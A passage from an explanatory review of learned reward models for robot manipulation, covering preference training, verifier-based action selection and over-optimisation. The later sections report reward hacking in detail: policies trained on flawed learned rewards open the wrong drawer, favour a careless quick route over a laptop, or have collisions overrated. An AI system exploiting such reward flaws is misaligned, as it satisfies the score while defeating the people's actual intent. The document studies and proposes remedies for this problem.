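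The same formula describes what reinforcement learning aims for when it includes a common penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the starting policy makes all four trips equally often and the penalty has strength T, the best possible policy makes them with the probabilities in the table. The result depends heavily on the starting policy. If that policy goes over the laptop 90% of the time and is slow on half its trips by either route, the best possible policy under a penalty of strength 1 makes trip C most often, 49% of the time, although the person ranked it third.

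### Why choosing needs less than training

If the four scores were 100, 3, 2 and 1, A would still be the best candidate. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that choosing among candidates and filtering data need only the right order, while reinforcement learning makes the strongest demands on a reward model.

Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so what the robot learns depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Suppose the arm can make trip B reliably or attempt trip A. The attempt succeeds 70% of the time, but otherwise a colleague blocks the way and the arm ends up making trip D. The attempt's average score is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 1.25, which is higher than B's 1.0, so the policy learns to attempt A. If D's score were −5, the trips would still be in the same order, but the attempt would average −0.1 and the policy would learn to make trip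 B.

These gaps reflect how consistently people chose, so whether a robot risks trip D can depend on how easily the raters could tell the trips apart rather than how much they worried about the laptop.

Reinforcement learning also depends on scores for behaviour that nobody has compared. A robot choosing among four trips uses only those trips' scores, but a policy in training can produce a fifth trip, such as pushing the mug along the table, and the network will score that too. If the score is too high, training makes the policy more likely to repeat that behaviour, which is how over-optimisation begins.

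Reward models can also put robot runs in the wrong order. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models' scores with people's scores for real robot runs from RoboArena. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly when the task was to pick up and place an object, but only 52% to 62% when the robot had to use a tool, such as a whiteboard eraser. Letting one of these models choose between two candidates in a tool-use task is therefore only a little better than choosing at random.

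### Reinforcement learning on the learned reward

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward usually follows the loop that Christiano and colleagues used, with people or a VLM comparing the new behaviour. Many systems also store the policy's past attempts with their scores, and recalculate those scores whenever the reward model changes. This is called relabelling.

Relabelling keeps the scores in the stored experience consistent. Before anyone has compared routes, the reward model might give 0.05 to a step that carries the mug over the keyboard. After a few rankings, it might give the same step −0.10. If the old score stayed in memory, the policy would train on both numbers for the same action.

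Some algorithms don't need relabelling because they discard their practice after each update. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* used one of these, proximal policy optimisation, to train a pair of simulated hands on tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Policies trained only to complete the tasks tended to twist or overstretch the fingers. Five people therefore watched pairs of videos and picked the more human-like movement, giving 1,000 answers in each of four rounds. The policy then trained on a sum of two rewards:

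reward = task reward + weight × average size of task reward × learned reward

Scaling the learned reward in this way keeps its influence similar on tasks whose rewards are large and tasks whose rewards are small.

The reward model received only a hand's joint positions and commands over about a third of a second. It could score how the fingers moved without information about the object or the task, so one model could serve all the tasks. The researchers also tried using hand-written penalties for torque and energy instead. On the bottle-cap task, these cut the success rate from 63% to zero, while the learned reward cut it only to 58%.

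*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a more recent method, stores all the robot's practice and relabels all of it whenever any part of the reward changes. Its reward also has two parts. A language model writes one part as code and revises it during training. The other is a neural network trained on a VLM's preferences between short videos.

The system also uses the preferences to choose its code. It generates four versions at a time and keeps the one that predicts the most preferences correctly. If the code were chosen by task completion alone, a policy rewarded only for driving in a nail might learn to hit it with the hammer's handle.

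The table shows average success rates on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs per task.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 56.8% |
| CoRe's learned part alone | 59.0% |
| CoRe's code alone | 83.4% |
| Both parts of CoRe | 99.0% |
| Simulator's own detailed reward | 99.3% |

The combination works, and it needed only 500 comparisons per task, compared with 5,000 for RL-VLM-F. When Ni and colleagues moved the trained policies to a real arm, it hammered in the nail in 80% of 20 attempts, compared with 35% for RL-VLM-F. But the code contributed more to the results than the learned preferences did, and the VLM's labels were rough. Across ten simulated tasks, the VLM picked the video with more of the task completed 51.5% of the time, picked the wrong video 15.0% of the time, and gave no preference for the rest.

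The experiment provides little evidence about how the robot performs an action. Ni and colleagues made the robot arm invisible in the images to focus the VLM on the objects. A preference could still reflect whether the head or the handle of the hammer struck the nail, but not whether the arm moved smoothly or came too close to something. The learned part of the reward also scores one image at a time, even though its labels come from videos.

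### Imitating the better recordings

Practising on a physical robot is slow, so engineers often prefer to improve a policy with recordings they already have:

1. The reward model scores each recorded run.
2. The engineers discard the runs with low scores, or give each run a weight that grows with its score.
3. The policy learns to imitate what remains.

If the recordings contain each mug trip once and the engineers keep the higher-scoring half, the policy learns to make trips A and B. If they instead weight each trip by the exponential of its score, a policy that imitates the weighted data perfectly makes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.60, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05. Random choice at a temperature of 1 gives the same probabilities, but with the trained policy the robot no longer needs the reward model when it delivers the mug.

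Weighting the recordings cannot add behaviour they lack. If every recorded trip crosses the laptop, the policy will cross it too. Filtering also throws away the bad runs, so the policy never learns what to avoid.

Liang and colleagues found that the strongest reward models pick out finished runs very reliably. They didn't train a policy on the selected runs, so their test doesn't show whether this selection would improve the robot's policy.

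Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on weighted recordings in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. A person supervised a simulated arm and took over when it got into difficulty. The researchers then used a method called Sirius to train the policy to imitate the recordings, with extra weight on the person's corrections. The policy succeeded in 40.5% of runs before this training and 39.5% afterwards. Imitating the same recordings without the extra weight gave a success rate of 39.0%.

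The researchers attribute this result to differences between the original demonstrations and the corrected runs, because a large policy struggles to imitate both at once. The weights depended on who was controlling the arm, not on a learned score, so a good reward model might still choose better ones. But the result shows that marking the most useful data isn't always enough.

### Asking the policy for a high score

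Bad runs are useful for training if the policy can distinguish them from good ones. In this method, the policy imitates every recorded run but receives the run's score as an extra input, so it learns what runs look like at different scores, such as 2.0 or −0.5. When the robot is working, an operator sets this input to a high score.

An operator who asks for a score of 2.0 should get trip A. Asking for 5.0 is riskier because no recording had that score, so the policy has to extrapolate.

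The scores also have to mean the same thing in every room. Suppose people rank trips in a kitchen and trips in an office but never compare a kitchen trip with an office trip. Rankings don't fix a zero point, so they can't determine how the two sets of scores relate. A request for a score of 2.0 might then produce a careful trip in one room and a careless one in the other.

One solution is to compare each action with what usually happens in the same situation. Liang and colleagues do this in RECAP, the method used to train a policy called π\*0.6. A value function predicts the total reward the robot can expect from its current situation. The advantage is the difference between how an action turned out and that prediction, and RECAP reduces it to a label that marks the action as good or not. The four mug trips average 0.75, so A and B would count as good and C and D would not. The policy then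 only has to learn the difference between two labels, but it can no longer distinguish A from B.

The policy in Freeform Preference Learning also takes scores as input. Most of its advantage seems to come from scoring each criterion separately, since policies trained the same way on a single overall score did only about as well as imitation.

### Sampling several actions and running the best

A reward model can also help a robot without changing its policy. The policy proposes several actions, the reward model scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Tian and colleagues describe a version that predicts what each action would lead to and scores that prediction. Many systems skip the prediction and score the action itself, using the current camera image.

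The benefit of sampling more plans depends on what the policy proposes. If the policy plans trip A 10% of the time, a set of four samples will include A 34% of the time, and a set of 16 will include it 81% of the time. More samples won't help if the policy never plans a route around the laptop.

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, measured how much the best sample improves as the number of samples grows. They took 1,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and had OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, propose up to 10,000 actions for each. A perfect judge, which knew what the demonstrator had actually done, then picked the closest. With 10,000 samples, the error was 59.3% lower. It followed an approximate power law:

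error ≈ a × (number of samples)^b

Here b is negative. If the law held from the first sample, each doubling of the samples would reduce the error by about 6.5%. Even random actions beat OpenVLA's single answer once a perfect judge had more than 100 to choose from, which shows how much the judge contributes.

A real robot has no such judge, so the researchers trained one. For each recorded moment, OpenVLA proposed several actions. The system compared them in pairs and labelled the action closer to the demonstrator's as the winner, which produced 20 million comparisons without human annotation. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these comparisons, using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss with an added term for how much closer the winner was. The model's scores therefore measure similarity to a demonstration, not anyone's preference between two ways of doing the task.

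At each moment, RoboMonkey works as follows:

1. OpenVLA proposes a few actions. Each consists of a small movement, a small rotation and a command to open or close the gripper.
2. A majority vote decides whether the gripper should be open or closed.
3. The system fits a bell curve to the proposed movements and rotations, then draws new candidates from it. This is much faster than asking OpenVLA for more.
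4. The trained judge, called a verifier, scores the candidates, and the robot carries out the best.

On four simulated tasks, RoboMonkey averaged 47.5% success, 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, its advantage was 25 points, or about 10 more successes in 40 attempts. The whole system makes about 1.5 decisions a second, which would be slow for catching a sliding mug.

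Choosing the best next movement is also different from choosing the best trip. All four mug trips may begin by lifting the mug, so the scores at that point can't show which route is better. The verifier would have to score the longer route higher as soon as the two routes separate, before the arm gets near the laptop.

### When choosing doesn't help

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses robots that move well but do the wrong thing, such as putting a plastic container in the oven instead of a drawer. Vision-language-action models are sensitive to wording, so a vision-language model rephrases the instruction several times before the robot starts. The policy proposes actions for each phrasing, and a verifier called CoVer scores every combination of phrasing and action.

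CoVer learned from demonstrations alone. In each batch of training examples, the action that belongs to an instruction and image competes with the actions from all the other examples:

P(correct match) = exp(score of the match) / (sum of exp(score) over all actions in the batch)

This has the same form as the first pick in Plackett-Luce, except that a demonstration determines the winner. CoVer can therefore learn which actions fit an instruction, but it isn't trained on which of two fitting actions people prefer.

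CoVer improved results by 22% on familiar simulated tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones, compared with training the policy further on the same data. On a real robot, the gain was 45 percentage points. Some of the benefit probably comes from rephrasing the instructions, which produces more varied candidates. With a perfect judge, rephrasing reduced the error more than sampling repeatedly with one wording.

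Gains like these can be hard to credit to the scorer because, as Liang and colleagues warn, they can come from sampling alone. In RoboMonkey, for example, the majority vote and the bell curve change the robot's actions before the verifier scores anything. A fair control would draw the same candidates and choose one at random, so any advantage over it must come from the scores.

A scorer can also make a robot worse. When Kwok and colleagues paired OpenVLA with V-GPS, an earlier method for ranking actions, the combination did worse than OpenVLA alone. The CoVer study tested a RoboMonkey verifier with another VLA, π0, on instructions worded to make it fail. Liang and colleagues report that the verifier cut the policy's simulated success "to under a fifth", which could mean either below 20% or less than a fifth of the original rate.

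The likely explanation is a mismatch between the scorer and the policy. RoboMonkey's verifier was trained on comparisons between actions that OpenVLA generated. The actions π0 generates may differ in ways those comparisons never covered, so their scores may be little better than guesses. The claim that choosing needs only the right order therefore holds only if the order is right for the candidates this particular policy generates.

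### Training the policy without a reward model

A separate reward model adds a step where errors can occur. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removes that step. Its method, PLARE, has a vision-language model compare short segments of recorded robot behaviour, each represented by its first, middle and last frames, and then trains the policy on the model's answers.

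The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but the policy's own probabilities replace the scores. Leaving out some adjustable constants, the formula is:

P(A over B) = (policy's probability of A's actions) / (policy's probability of A's actions + policy's probability of B's actions)

Suppose the policy currently gives trip A a probability of 0.2 and trip B a probability of 0.4. The formula predicts that people prefer A 33% of the time, so the loss is 1.10 when someone prefers A. Training then raises the probability of A relative to B. If the two probabilities swap, the prediction rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. The policy serves as its own reward model, so fitting it to the preferences also changes what the robot does.

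The table shows average success rates on four simulated tasks. All the methods learned from the same recordings, about half of which showed successes.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 51.9% |
| RL-VLM-F, with a learned reward | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 70.0% |
| PLARE's training method with correct labels | 78.3% |

PLARE's lead over RL-VLM-F comes largely from one task, opening a drawer, where PLARE succeeded 84.9% of the time and RL-VLM-F 67.4%. The two were practically equal at sweeping a puck into a hole. PLARE does without a reward model, but that may not explain its whole lead, because it also compares three frames per segment, while RL-VLM-F normally compares single images. Training a version of RL-VLM-F on PLARE's labels would separate the two explanations. Luu and colleagues' results with correct labels suggest that more accurate labels would help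 about as much as the change of method did.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' GRAPE method applies the same idea to whole runs. It ranks them by whether they succeeded, how likely the policy was to produce them, and a penalty based on key points in the scene. The policy then learns to favour the better runs. Xia and colleagues object that this requires pairs of runs that start from the same conditions, which are hard to get on a real robot. If the arm spills coffee, for example, nobody can recreate the exact conditions before the spill to try another action.

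Their own method, HAPO, needs no pairs. A person supervises the robot and takes over when necessary. HAPO marks the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, and the person's corrections as desirable. It then compares the new policy with the old one:

r = log(new probability of the action / old probability of the action)

For a desirable action, training maximises σ(r − z), where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula and z measures how far the whole policy has moved. For an undesirable action, it maximises σ(z − r). If z is zero, doubling the probability of a desirable action raises σ(r − z) from 0.50 to 0.67, and halving the probability of an undesirable action raises σ(z − r) by the same amount.

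Some VLAs divide each direction of movement into numbered steps and predict a number, as a language model predicts a word. If the right answer is step 100, ordinary training treats a prediction of 101 as simply wrong, even though the movement is nearly the same. HAPO therefore measures the actual distance between movements. It gives more weight to corrections that the policy is still far from reproducing and to mistakes that it is still close to repeating.

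The table shows average success in four simulated tasks, then successes with a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. The arm made 20 attempts in the usual setting, 20 with the stick in a different position, 20 with a different background and 20 with a stick of a different colour.

| Training | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 25 of 80 |
| Imitation with corrections added | 39.0% | 22 of 80 |
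| GRAPE's objective | 41.5% | 36 of 80 |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 45 of 80 |

The real-world results are more convincing than the simulated ones, since HAPO did best in all four settings. The simulated percentages are consistent with 50 runs per task, which would give the 7.5-point gain a standard error of about 5 points. The comparison with GRAPE isn't a full test of that method, because it uses only GRAPE's training objective, on examples that Xia and colleagues chose based on when a person took over from the robot.

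Marking only the ten actions before a takeover also limits what the policy can learn about intent. The real arm's demonstrations ran at 20 actions a second, so ten actions cover half a second. If someone grabs the arm just before it passes over the laptop, HAPO marks the last half second of the approach as undesirable, but not the decision a few seconds earlier to take the short route.

### Did people prefer the new behaviour?

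Nearly all of these experiments measure whether the robot completed the task. That is a sensible test for tasks involving a drawer or a nail, but a robot that has learned to take the long way around the laptop completes its task no more often than before. Researchers have to ask people about the new behaviour to find out whether training captured the preference.

Of these studies, only *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* did so. The five people who had supplied the training comparisons watched pairs of videos from the original policies and from policies trained with the learned reward. They again picked the more human-like movement, or answered "not sure" if they saw no clear difference.

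| Tasks | Trained policy | Original policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, after one round | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| Training tasks, after four rounds | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| Four new tasks, after four rounds | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

After four rounds, the trained policy won 73% of the comparisons in which people saw a difference, but its average success rate on the same tasks was 47%, compared with 55% for the original policy. Judging the training therefore requires both measures. On the new tasks, success hardly changed, at 47% compared with 48%.

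The result has two limits. The same five people supplied the training answers and the final judgements, so the study shows that the policy moved towards their taste, but not that other people would share it. They also judged how human the movement looked, whereas someone who needs a bottle opened might accept a strange grip if the hand succeeded more often.

Other robotics studies, including those by Nayak and colleagues and by Palan and colleagues, have put similar questions to only a few judges. A larger test could use RoboArena. As Tian and colleagues describe it, an evaluator runs several policies on the same task without knowing which is which, scores each run, and explains which of two runs was better and why. Entering the versions of a policy from before and after preference training would measure success and preference in the same runs.

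## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard on a learned reward?

A policy can earn rising scores from a reward model while its behaviour gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The scores are roughly right early in training, while the robot's runs still resemble those people have compared. Later, the robot produces unfamiliar runs, and training also favours any that the model overrates.

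The more runs the policy tries, the more the reward model tends to overrate the highest-scoring one. Suppose a robot makes many equally good trips carrying a mug, and the model's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model overrates the highest-scoring trip by 1.5 points if there are 10 trips, 2.5 points if there are 100, and 3.9 points if there are 10,000.

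### The mug trips with a little time pressure

A model that lacks important information can also be wrong about trips that people have ranked. Suppose it gets only the last frame and gives 1 point for a full mug on the table. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so suppose each step of delay reduces the reward by 1%. The step counts below are invented.

| Trip | Person's rank | Steps | Score after discounting |
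|---|---|---|---|
| A, around the laptop, slow | 1 | 40 | 0.67 |
| B, around the laptop, quick | 2 | 20 | 0.82 |
| C, over the laptop, slow | 3 | 30 | 0.74 |
| D, over the laptop, quick | 4 | 15 | 0.86 |

Training on these scores selects D, the person's last choice, even though nobody asked the robot to hurry. A spill would score 0 because it would show in the last frame. But if B never spills, D still has the highest average score as long as it spills less than about one time in 20. The laptop's owner would probably want a much lower risk of a spill.

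### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful run counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The arm used a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The policy first learned from demonstrations. Each training run then adjusted about 252 million parameters over 5,040 practice attempts, while the reward model stayed fixed. As a control, the researchers trained the same policy on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives averages over three to five training runs, with 512 test attempts for each trained policy.

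| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| ROBOMETER | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Success rates were good with all three rewards, but with both learned rewards the policy also opened the wrong drawer far more often. The control used the same task and training method and showed no such increase, so the learned rewards must have caused it.

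ROBOMETER also looked accurate before training, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the starting policy's 424 failures were attempts that mostly made little progress, and ROBOMETER scored successes above those 91% of the time. For the other 72, the wrong-drawer failures, it did so only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because the easier failures made up 83% of the total (0.83 × 91% + 0.17 × 54% ≈ 85%).

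The average scores explain why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. The formula for a policy penalised for drifting multiplies each outcome's starting share by exp(score / T), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If every run gets its group's average score and T is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 47%. These figures are close to the measured ones. Under a strong penalty for drifting, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above that of the other runs. Wrong-drawer failures could therefore become more common even though ROBOMETER scored them slightly below successes on average.

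Stronger selection can also reduce success. In a simpler version of the experiment, training could only choose which of 24 fixed sets of random numbers the policy would refine. The policy was an earlier one whose wrong-drawer failures scored slightly higher than its successes. In one training run, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on the simulator's measure instead gave 54 successes.

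The problem also appeared on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training with ROBOMETER and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with ROBOMETER and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

The camera images showed which drawer had opened, but ROBOMETER's scores hardly depended on which one the instruction named. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", runs that opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. The last-frame mug model has a different problem, because its input doesn't contain the route.

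The effect depends on the scene. In another task, the arm had to stack a red cube with a similar cube nearby. Training with ROBOMETER raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in one arrangement but eliminated them in two others. Luo and colleagues had predicted all three results from the starting policy's scores.

Engineers can make the same check before training. They run the starting policy, label each outcome, score the runs and see whether the unwanted ones score higher than the runs they compete with. The check needed 120 to 512 runs and gave the right answer in all nine of the paper's main studies, although two of the predictions were made after training. It requires someone to know which unwanted outcome to look for.

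### Behaviour that people reject

People also reject runs for subtler reasons than a wrong drawer. Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with people's scores from RoboArena on seven kinds of task. ReWiND was trained on successful recordings and altered copies that served as failures. GVL prompted GPT-5 to analyse and score the frames. Robo-Dopamine was a vision-language model further trained on automatically constructed progress labels.

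Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tasks, picking and placing, to the hardest, tool use. It was in the low or mid 60s for pouring and reorienting objects.

In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the run high rewards. In another, a robot poured some nuts outside a plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

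Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically overrate bad behaviour. The accuracy figures alone don't show this, because a model can also put two runs in the wrong order by underrating the better one. The evidence for overrating comes mainly from individual videos, and the lid video came from the researchers' own robot, not RoboArena. The researchers also summed the scores from every step, so if the runs differed in length, summing could have caused some of the errors.

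One possible explanation is that cameras don't record force, touch or sound. The researchers reply that people can judge these runs accurately without force or touch readings. This is a good answer for visible failures, such as a lid hitting a bowl, but not for every kind of failure.

The researchers then added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failure raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. They didn't train a policy on any of these rewards, so the study doesn't show whether a robot would learn to hit the bowl. The drawer result suggests that it could, if such collisions score higher than the runs they compete with.

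### Which remedies address which failure?

The table lists five remedies and whether each would stop the robot from learning trip D if the reward model received only the last frame.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Stops trip D? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the policy's new behaviour | Nobody has compared the runs it now produces | no |
| Limiting how far the policy moves | Training leaves familiar behaviour | only slows the change |
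| Penalising uncertain scores | A model overrates an unfamiliar run by chance | no |
| Agent-aware regularisation | The reward model doesn't keep up with the policy | no |
| A separate safety constraint | A high score outweighs a danger | yes, if it measures the route |

Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment, in which comparisons collected only at the start led to endless rallies, is early evidence for collecting new comparisons throughout training. *CriticHack* tested a similar approach with simulator labels instead of human comparisons. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled runs, most of them from policies they had trained during development. When they used the classifier's scores to train a different drawer policy, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Training with ROBOMETER from the same starting policy raised success by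 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points.

People can also judge dangerous behaviour before the robot tries it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method in which people give feedback on artificial trajectories. In one test, its reward model recognised every unsafe state, although the program had never visited one during training. Methods that used only real trajectories rarely encountered unsafe states, so they didn't learn about them, and their programs often crashed.

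New comparisons would not help the last-frame mug model, because its inputs would still be identical for the option people prefer and the one they reject. But its accuracy on these comparisons would stay near 50%, so the engineers could at least see that something was wrong.

A penalty for drifting from the starting policy keeps the robot closer to behaviour that people have compared. But in the drawer experiment that began from a different policy, wrong-drawer failures had already risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, and by 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at the later checks. Success also rose at every check, so stopping early would have given up some of the improvement. In the main experiment, policies trained on the simulator's measure moved about as far from the starting policy as those trained with ROBOMETER, so distance didn't separate good training from bad.

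Limiting how far training moves the policy from its starting point can preserve care that the robot already takes. Suppose the starting policy makes trip A 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. With the discounted scores above, the best policy under a penalty of strength 1 makes trip D only 1.2% of the time. At a strength of 0.05 it makes trip D 27% of the time, and at 0.02, 88%.

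**Uncertain scores.** Engineers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward when the models' scores differ. Suppose three models score trip B at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and score pushing the mug along the table at 3.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Both sets of scores average 1.0. Using the lowest score as the reward gives 0.9 for trip B and −0.5 for pushing the mug. Subtracting half the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, from the average gives 1.0 and −0.1.

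*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes both rules for language models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that taking the lowest score prevents over-optimisation only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, and that this rule can be too cautious. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), a penalty weight of 10 reduced reward hacking in a language model, while a weight of 50 kept the model from learning a stable strategy.

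These methods can't detect a mistake that all the models share. ROBOMETER and RoboReward 8B both scored wrong-drawer failures well above the average run, so combining them would probably not have solved the problem. Similarly, ten models that receive only the last frame would each give the four mug trips the same score.

**Agent-aware regularisation.** Singh and colleagues include the current policy's performance in the reward model's training, as part of the VARP method:

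loss = preference loss − λ × average total reward of the current policy's runs

The number λ sets the strength of the second term. In simulation, with a script providing correct preference labels, this reduced a measure of disagreement with the simulator's reward from 0.35 to 0.15. *REBEL* (2023) proposes a similar term to correct for the changing mix of behaviour during training.

A weakness of the formula is that its second term pushes up the score for whatever the policy currently does. If the policy has started to carry mugs over the laptop, only the preferences push the score for doing so back down, and a last-frame model can't use those preferences to tell the routes apart.

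A separate constraint, such as a rule that the arm never carries liquid above a keyboard, would exclude trips C and D regardless of their scores. The rule needs its own information about where the mug and keyboard are, so it can work even when the reward model lacks that information.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) used recordings of real robots to test an audit separate from the reward score. In each of 60 selections, the system chose one of five recorded runs, using either the score alone or the score plus the audit. With the audit, 42 of the selected runs completed the task without problems such as collisions, up from 35 with the score alone. In one case, the audit rejected a high-scoring run that had hit an obstacle. The test covered only choosing among recordings, so it doesn't show how reliable the audit would be if a policy were trained against it.

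A constraint can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward whenever the arm moved an object the instruction hadn't named. This failed on the drawer task because successful runs often nudged the other drawers.

Their more effective fix put the unnamed objects back in their original positions in the simulator, rendered the images again and had ROBOMETER score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. Policies trained this way succeeded in 31.3% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.0%, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%, from 24.2% with ordinary ROBOMETER training.

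This repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. It also removes evidence of damage to anything the instruction doesn't name. If the instruction mentions only the mug and the table, putting the laptop back before scoring would hide that the arm had knocked it to the floor.
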